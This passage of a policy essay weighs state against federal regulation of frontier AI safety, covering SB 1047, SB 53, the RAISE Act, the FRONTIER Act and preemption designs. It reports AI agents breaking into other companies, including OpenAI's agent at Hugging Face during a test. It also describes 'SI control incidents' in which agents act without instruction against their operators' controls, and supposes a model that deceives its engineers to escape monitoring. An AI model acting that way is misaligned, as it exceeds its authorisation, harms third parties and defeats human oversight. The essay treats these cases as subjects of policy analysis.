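Eight of California's Democratic members of the House wrote to Newsom opposing the bill on 15 August. Four days later, two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. They recalled defending California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution from federal preemption, which suggests they did not oppose state regulation in general. But they thought states should defer to Congress when "the federal interest is substantial", as they believed it was here,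 and added that only the federal government could negotiate international agreements on AI.

After the veto, Zoe Lofgren said in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". More than two years later, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

OpenAI still makes a version of the argument. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer wrote in July 2026 that "States should not be asked to manage significant national security risks" (Lehane, 2026). He thought highly technical reviews should go to federal experts, who have more resources and can work closely with developers.

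### The sponsor's reply

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, answered OpenAI's letter the day it was sent. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing the bill's safety plans, but it didn't argue that developers should be free to skip safety tests or build models they couldn't shut down.

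Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the subject but doubted that it would. He argued that if California had waited for Congress to act on data privacy, its residents would have had no protection. He has been right about Congress so far. But California's privacy law is a weak precedent for the security argument, because a state doesn't need to know anything about weapons to regulate how companies use people's data.

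He also argued that testing models for catastrophic risks could only strengthen national security. Two former defence officials supported the bill: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, who had overseen the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Their support shows that not all security experts wanted states to stay out, but it doesn't show that California's officials could tell a good test from a bad one. OpenAI's doubts about state expertise were the stronger part of its case.

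### What OpenAI supports now

OpenAI has since come to support state frontier AI laws, at least as a temporary measure. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal framework based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reproduces a summary saying that the framework would preempt "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", which would include the laws it is based on.

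In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports one expert's view that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive. The company has an interest in shaping rules that its rivals would also have to follow, but the rules could still be good.

In September OpenAI went further. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. He endorsed four more California bills. OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them, but reconsidered because AI capabilities had jumped.

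One of the four, AB 1864, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, which would make it harder for someone to build a pathogen they had designed with AI. OpenAI said in 2024 that federal agencies were best placed to manage biological risks. Under AB 1864, the state could enforce the standards without deciding for itself which DNA sequences are dangerous.

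OpenAI's position is now much narrower and easier to defend. It accepts state rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits until Congress acts, but it wants federal agencies to lead testing of the most advanced models and Congress to eventually set a single national standard.

### Tests that experts haven't agreed on

Engineers and examiners already knew the controls that Part 500 requires, such as encryption. Nobody has a comparable checklist for deciding whether a frontier model is safe.

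One of Lofgren's main objections to SB 1047, in the letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, was that the bill would make developers follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that didn't yet exist. Much of the problem remains. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found no agreed way to measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or how likely its developer was to lose control of it.

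Existing tests can also be hard to interpret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, developed it with the federal government's AI testing centre. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%. A regulator could use these scores to compare what models know about chemistry, but not to decide how much knowledge makes a model dangerous.

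Agents are even harder to test, because they take many steps to complete a task. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that earlier tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as booking and cancelling the wrong flight first.

These problems of capacity weaken the case for letting a state set pass marks or decide which models developers may release. A federal regulator would face them too. But they are a much weaker objection to the existing state laws, which let developers choose their own tests. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 in a press release as writing developers' voluntary commitments into law. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but welcomed its public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 contains both. If developers publish how they test their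 models, other researchers can also work out which methods are worth copying.

Protecting model weights is one part of frontier AI safety that does rest on established practice. Developers can use the same kinds of access controls, encryption and monitoring that banks use to protect customer accounts. The current laws mainly require large developers to describe how they protect the weights, so a state that wanted to go further could copy Part 500's requirements for these controls almost directly.

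### One product sold in every state

Part 500 covers thousands of firms, from global insurers to local mortgage brokers. The frontier AI laws cover only a few companies, and Lehane says frontier rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Each of these companies sells largely the same models throughout the country. Training separate models for Illinois and Indiana would make little sense, so if a developer improved its safeguards because of an Illinois audit, users in Indiana would probably get the improvements too.

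When opponents said that companies would leave California, Wiener replied that SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business there, wherever it was based. That answers the objection well, but it also supports OpenAI's complaint that a state could end up regulating for the whole country. If a California law made software worse for people in Indiana, they couldn't vote out the legislators who passed it.

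The legal objection is fairly weak. The pork case made clear that a state law isn't invalid just because it changes what companies do elsewhere. A state law would be at greater risk if it contradicted another state's. At the panel Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, described a related problem in online safety, where some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. The three frontier AI laws don't create an obvious contradiction of that kind.

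State rules could interfere more seriously with federal work if they delayed a model's release. In his July article, Lehane warned that inconsistent rules could slow efforts to get capable models to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Suppose one state required its approval for every new model and took three months to decide. A power company elsewhere might want the model to find flaws in its software before attackers did. The developer could withhold the model only in the slow state, but it might prefer to delay the release everywhere. None of the three current laws requires a state's approval before release, so for now the concern is about what states might do next.

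The small number of developers also makes regulation easier. New York's DIGIT doesn't have to supervise thousands of firms, and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an audit. But Lofgren and Eshoo worried that when a law applies to only a few large companies, those companies can influence the regulator to protect their own power. OpenAI's active support for rules in several states makes that worry reasonable.

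Frontier AI companies operate nationwide, so one good state law can protect people across the country, as California's breach-notification law did after the ChoicePoint breach. This favors a few states passing nearly identical laws over fifty states passing different ones.

### Catastrophes that cross state lines

After a data breach, a company can usually work out which Californians had their Social Security numbers exposed. The frontier AI laws mostly address disasters that may never happen. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak could start in any state or in another country, and it might infect Californians who had never used the model.

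Lofgren and Eshoo argued that a California restriction on open models would achieve little, because someone could release the same model in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons. Their argument works well against a rule that applies only to releases from California, but not against one that covers every developer doing business there. A Texas company that released its model from Austin would still be covered unless it gave up the Californian market. A foreign company with no American business might ignore California's law, but it could probably ignore a federal law too.

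States also regulate other dangers that could harm their neighbours. New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to prevent rare disasters, such as a chlorine cloud that could drift into New York. But the plants were in New Jersey, so its inspectors could visit them. A state that regulates frontier AI may have none of the developer's staff or computers in the state.

The legal effect is modest. A state may protect its residents from a danger that also threatens everyone else. But if a court weighed a state law's local benefits against its burden on interstate trade, it might give the state little credit for protecting people elsewhere.

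The bigger, practical problem is that most states have too little reason to pay for expertise on catastrophic risks. If Vermont paid for a team of biologists who helped prevent a national disaster, almost all the people it protected would live in other states. This weak incentive weakens the case for leaving catastrophic risks to the states permanently. California is a partial exception because so many developers are based there. It would suffer if it drove them away, which gives it good reason to avoid needless burdens.

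States would also struggle to learn whether their AI laws work. Researchers could study breach-notification laws by counting complaints about identity theft, but a state that goes ten years without an AI catastrophe can't tell whether its law prevented one. It needs reports of near misses, but the three laws' definitions of a critical safety incident leave out many events that do no serious harm.

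### When the AI itself causes the harm

When ransomware shuts down a bank, the bank is a victim, even if its poor security made the attack easier. An AI developer, by contrast, may have caused the danger. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on what they call an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in an SI control incident.

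The agencies define an incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security controls. An unauthorised payment that an agent makes on its own initiative can count, but one that a criminal tricks it into making doesn't, because the agencies treat the agent as following the criminal's instructions.

This difference strengthens the legal case for state regulation. States have long regulated businesses whose products or factories endanger the public, and they let injured people sue. Penalising a developer for a break-in by its own agents is also easier to justify than fining Order Express after criminals attacked it.

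State reporting of AI incidents is also less likely to interfere with federal investigations. Police sometimes delay breach notices because publicity could warn the thieves. If a developer's own agent broke into a system, there may be no criminals to warn. The report might still need to stay confidential if it described an unrepaired software flaw. And if foreign spies stole the developer's model weights, the developer would be a victim, and the FBI might have good reason to want the theft kept quiet.

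An AI developer may also be able to conceal more than a bank can. Customers notice when a bank's payments stop, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent entered another company's network. Requiring AI developers to report incidents is therefore more valuable than requiring banks to do so.

OpenAI now supports a rule for such cases. Lehane wants a developer to give prompt written notice if, during development or evaluation, its model gets around another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. A hacked company currently has to warn its customers, while this rule would make the developer warn the hacked company. It's a good idea, but it should also cover agents already on the market, since a break-in is just as serious when a customer is using the agent.

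The eight House members argued that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" (Roll Call, 2024). That argument is fair when a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but much less persuasive when a developer's own agents break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because no outside user was involved. States could reasonably hold developers to a higher standard for break-ins by their own agents.

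### Federal oversight in late 2026

If Part 500 had turned out badly, federal supervisors would still have checked security at many of the same banks, but no federal agency supervises frontier AI in that way.

The main federal testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had no permanent leader since.

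The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, although others think the connection could bring it more attention and money.

New York's $10.4 million budget for the RAISE Act is slightly more than CAISSI receives in a year. The comparison is rough, because New York's figure includes new computer systems and CAISSI can work with other federal agencies, including the NSA. Still, it's hard to argue that the federal government has put far more money into the subject and that states should therefore leave it to Washington.

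Most of the other federal measures are voluntary:

- In August the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) appeared in September.
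- In September President Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reports that his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they do.
- The October advice from NIST, the NSA and CISA doesn't bind anyone either, though courts and insurers may come to treat it as a standard of reasonable care.

Developers also hire outside firms to evaluate their safety practices. But they can limit what those firms see or stop using them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its federal examiner.

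The lack of binding federal oversight greatly strengthens the case for state action. A state law may be the only safety rule written for frontier models that a developer can't abandon at will, and there is little federal supervision for it to duplicate or disrupt. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress preempts state laws before the federal system is ready, there may be a period when neither is working. Congress may also take time to act. After Democrats won both houses in November, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states might move faster than Congress.

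State disclosure rules have also become more useful. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that required secrecy. If federal agencies test models but publish nothing, the public will depend more on the documents that state laws require developers to publish.

Weak federal oversight also makes the states' job harder. DFS can compare findings with federal examiners when it supervises a bank, but DIGIT has no federal counterpart that examines frontier developers. State officials also have little access to classified information, so they may not know whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon reveals something secret. A better-funded CAISI could help both state officials and Congress. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the centre would have to test the most capable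 models, but it could only recommend safeguards and couldn't block a release.

After reports on the Hugging Face break-in, the lawmakers behind the three state laws asked leading AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They could only ask, because none of their laws requires a developer to slow down. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says that outside experts should verify the agreement and that it wouldn't replace state or federal action.

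## What kind of federal AI law would let state security rules work?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it will have to decide what happens to state laws. It could keep stricter state rules, replace them, let one filing satisfy both state and federal requirements, or stop states from adding duties for a while.

To compare these options, suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model has deceived its engineers to escape their monitoring. New York requires a report to DIGIT within 72 hours, and a hypothetical new federal law requires one to the Commerce Department within five days.

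### Four designs

Under a federal floor, New York keeps its deadline and the developer files two reports. The closest cybersecurity precedent is the savings clause in Gramm-Leach-Bliley, which let New York add Part 500 to the federal rules for banks.

Under a federal ceiling, the developer reports only to the Commerce Department. Congress can still let states help enforce the federal rule, so that New York's attorney general could sue if the developer missed the five-day deadline. Congress did this for junk email in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules. The Act displaced most state laws written specifically for commercial email, including a strict California law about to take effect, but left general state laws on fraud and computer crime in place.

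With federal equivalence, the developer sends its report to the Commerce Department, and New York accepts that report instead of requiring a separate one. Virginia's breach-notification law does something similar for banks that follow federal notification rules. The three frontier AI laws already have equivalence clauses, but these clauses only work if there is a suitable federal rule.

A temporary freeze would let New York keep its 72-hour rule but stop it from making changes such as widening its definition of an incident. The closest precedent in cybersecurity is the Department of Homeland Security's 2007 chemical-plant rule, which left New Jersey's existing requirements in place but put any later ones at risk until Congress intervened eight months later. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016,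 so state legislators have reason to doubt that a freeze on AI laws would end on time.

| Design | Duplicate reports | State experiment | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Floor** | Continue | Continues | State and federal officials both hold it |
| **Ceiling with state enforcement** | End | Ends in the subjects the ceiling covers | Federal officials hold it; states see what federal law lets them see |
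| **Federal equivalence** | Mostly end | Continues, but unusual state duties still need separate filings | States see it only if they get a copy |
| **Freeze on new duties** | Continue, but don't increase | Stops until the freeze ends | No change |

Congress can combine these designs. The best combination for state security rules is a floor with federal equivalence for reports. States could still require more than the federal law, and a developer would write one report for both federal and state agencies. If the report explained how a model had helped design a nerve agent, the federal agency could withhold the chemistry and send states the rest. The main drawback is that developers would still have to follow any additional state duties.

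### Three federal documents that don't displace state law

For a year, the executive branch has been trying to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order binds federal agencies, so the Justice Department had to set up its task force, but it can't cancel the RAISE Act.

It also puts financial pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast reports that states with "onerous" AI laws can't get the part of a federal broadband fund that pays for things other than building networks. A state can keep its law and give up the money, or sue and argue that only Congress may attach such a condition.

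In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which has no legal force, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House's argument that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. If Congress agreed, it could preempt all three frontier AI laws. But banking and insurance are interstate businesses too, and Congress has left states plenty of room to regulate their security.

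On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A final version would explain how the FTC interprets federal law, but it wouldn't bind states or courts. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

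The proposed wording also leaves open the difficult question of whether a particular state rule conflicts with federal law. The FTC's main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company can obey that ban and still report an incident to New York, so the FTC's theory looks weak when applied to the reporting rules in the frontier AI laws.

Political pressure may have had more effect than the legal force of any of these documents. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

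The administration didn't need a lawsuit to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia's bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it.

No court appears to have ruled on whether federal law preempts SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January, so a ruling on either may not come soon.

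### The freeze in the June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a temporary freeze on some state AI laws before they wrote the FRONTIER Act. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated what happened at or after a model's deployment.

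The draft would have done more than freeze new duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could also preempt the three existing frontier laws. The draft's line between what states could and couldn't regulate was also bad for security, because a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in.

GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That extension would have been useful to companies' security teams, but Congress could renew the Act without freezing any state's AI laws.

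On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith reports this remark as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the bill's July text has no three-year limit. Its restrictions on states would last until Congress changed them.

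### What the FRONTIER Act would stop states doing

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety frameworks and test results
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks
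- reports to government about safety and security incidents

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, New York might be able to enforce an identical rule but not a stricter one.

The sponsors wanted the clause to cover existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. The words "or enforce" support reading the clause that way, but a summary isn't part of the law, and a judge would start with the text. Congress should say in the law itself whether existing laws survive.

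States would keep quite a lot of power outside the three subjects. The bill's savings clauses protect general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include Part 500 and the breach-notification laws. They also preserve rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors and rules for state purchasing. New York could probably use its purchasing rules to require incident reports from developers that sell to its agencies. Whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they aren't among the three subjects.

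The ban on state rules is wider than the federal duties that would replace them. The duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban covers state rules for anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the Act wouldn't require the company to report an incident and would stop states from requiring it. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. All three current frontier laws use the same threshold, so this gap wouldn't reduce their coverage, but states would lose the chance to close it first.

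Bullock (2025) sensibly argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress should avoid such gaps by preempting state law only as far as its own policies reach. He notes that Congress typically divided authority over earlier technologies in stages. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, but Congress didn't give a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale power until 1935. Nobody in the 1880s could have worked out the right division. He still thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, because so much of it is interstate commerce.

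The bill could also block state rules before the federal ones take effect. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so states might have to stop enforcing their rules immediately. But large developers wouldn't have to publish their federal frameworks or get their first audits until at least a year after the law passed, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the matching federal duty is in force.

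### What states would get in return

The federal rules would be stronger in several ways than the state laws they replaced. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which the state definitions may not cover. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred, as they will in New York.

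The bill would also close a gap in the states' penalties by fining a start-up that trained a frontier model up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident, whatever its revenue. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need yearly audits. The very largest would need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. This assessment would be stricter than the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

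The federal government would have more control over sensitive information. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Commerce Department the full version, so officials could check whether the redactions were justified. The department would have to restrict incident reports to staff who needed them.

State attorneys general could request incident reports and developers' regular summaries of risks from internal use. They could also sue developers that broke the federal rules, after notifying the U.S. Attorney General where feasible. If federal lawyers sued over the same violations, the state case would have to wait.

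DIGIT would lose most of its work on frontier developers. Under the bill, reports go to state attorneys general, not to specialist offices like DIGIT. New York's attorney general might pass them on, but the bill doesn't guarantee that the access rules would allow this.

A California resident could therefore be better protected under this ceiling than under SB 53 alone. But states couldn't fix flaws found later in the federal rules. Congress wrote a better definition of an incident than the states did, but it had their laws to learn from. If AI developers found a way around the new definition, states would have to wait for Congress to close the loophole. That could take a long time, because Congress has been considering breach-notification bills since 2003 without replacing the state laws.

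The bill itself will expire if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and someone would then have to introduce it again. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had 11 bipartisan cosponsors as of November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### What the technology industry, EPIC and the governors want

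The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and that conflicting rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the act, makes a similar case for uniform safety standards.

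CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, rather than savings on compliance, based on the group's own assumptions. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these covered many subjects.

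The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws are so similar and apply mainly to very large companies. Schruers could fairly reply that the next few states might pass laws that differ more.

EPIC wants Congress to keep stronger state laws. Alan Butler, its executive director, told the panel that Congress should find the best protections the states have created and match them. He would leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption, so federal law would override state law if a developer couldn't obey both. This would protect state experiments but do little about duplicate reports, since a developer can file both.

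On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under the proposal, states could still govern how people and businesses use AI in areas the states already regulate.

That division works well for an insurer using AI to assess claims, but it doesn't protect the RAISE Act, which regulates the companies that build frontier models and covers catastrophes that could easily cross state lines. Congress could follow the governors' proposal closely and still preempt the RAISE Act, SB 53 and most of SB 315. Governors who want to keep those laws should ask for control over how AI is used and for federal frontier safety rules that states can exceed.

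### Who decides whether New York's deadline is more protective?

Trahan's outline of 19 November would change section 9(b) to what she calls "floor preemption": the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She hasn't released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

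The outline would preserve state laws only if someone could tell which ones were more protective than the federal law. Suppose the final federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. New York's 72-hour deadline would look more protective because officials would learn of the danger sooner. A developer could argue that an early report is more likely to be wrong, and that writing it takes engineers away from containing the model. A judge would probably side with New York, since the developer could correct its report later.

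If the federal deadline were 48 hours, New York's would clearly be weaker, but it isn't obvious how much of New York's law the federal law would override. If it overrode only the deadline, a developer would still have to report to DIGIT. If it overrode the whole reporting duty, DIGIT would get no reports unless the federal agency shared its own.

The July bill raises an even harder case because its deadline is the same as New York's. Broadband Breakfast's account of Trahan's outline covers stronger and weaker state laws but not equal ones. New York could argue that its rule protects people more because state officials also get the report and can warn residents. A developer could reply that a second copy of the same report adds no protection. The federal definition of an incident is also wider than New York's, so comparing the whole laws could give a different answer from comparing only their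 deadlines.

Congress could let a federal agency decide whether a state law is more protective, as Gramm-Leach-Bliley does with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. For AI, the obvious choice would be the Commerce Department. But an administration that cuts funding to states with "onerous" AI laws might be reluctant to call many of those laws more protective. Letting each state judge its own law would be too lenient, because few states would rule against themselves.

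If Congress named nobody, the courts would decide. A developer might sue New York before the deadline applied, or refuse to report and argue preemption as a defense if the attorney general sued. Judges are more independent than either government, but a ruling could take years, and courts in California and New York might disagree.

The courts are still the best choice if Congress gives them a clear test. The law should tell them to compare one duty at a time and to count a shorter deadline or a wider definition of an incident as more protective. It should also keep a state rule in force until a court finds it weaker than the federal one.

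Congress could then let a developer meet both laws by sending one report to both governments by the earlier deadline. New York would hear about a dangerous model within 72 hours even if the federal deadline were 15 days.
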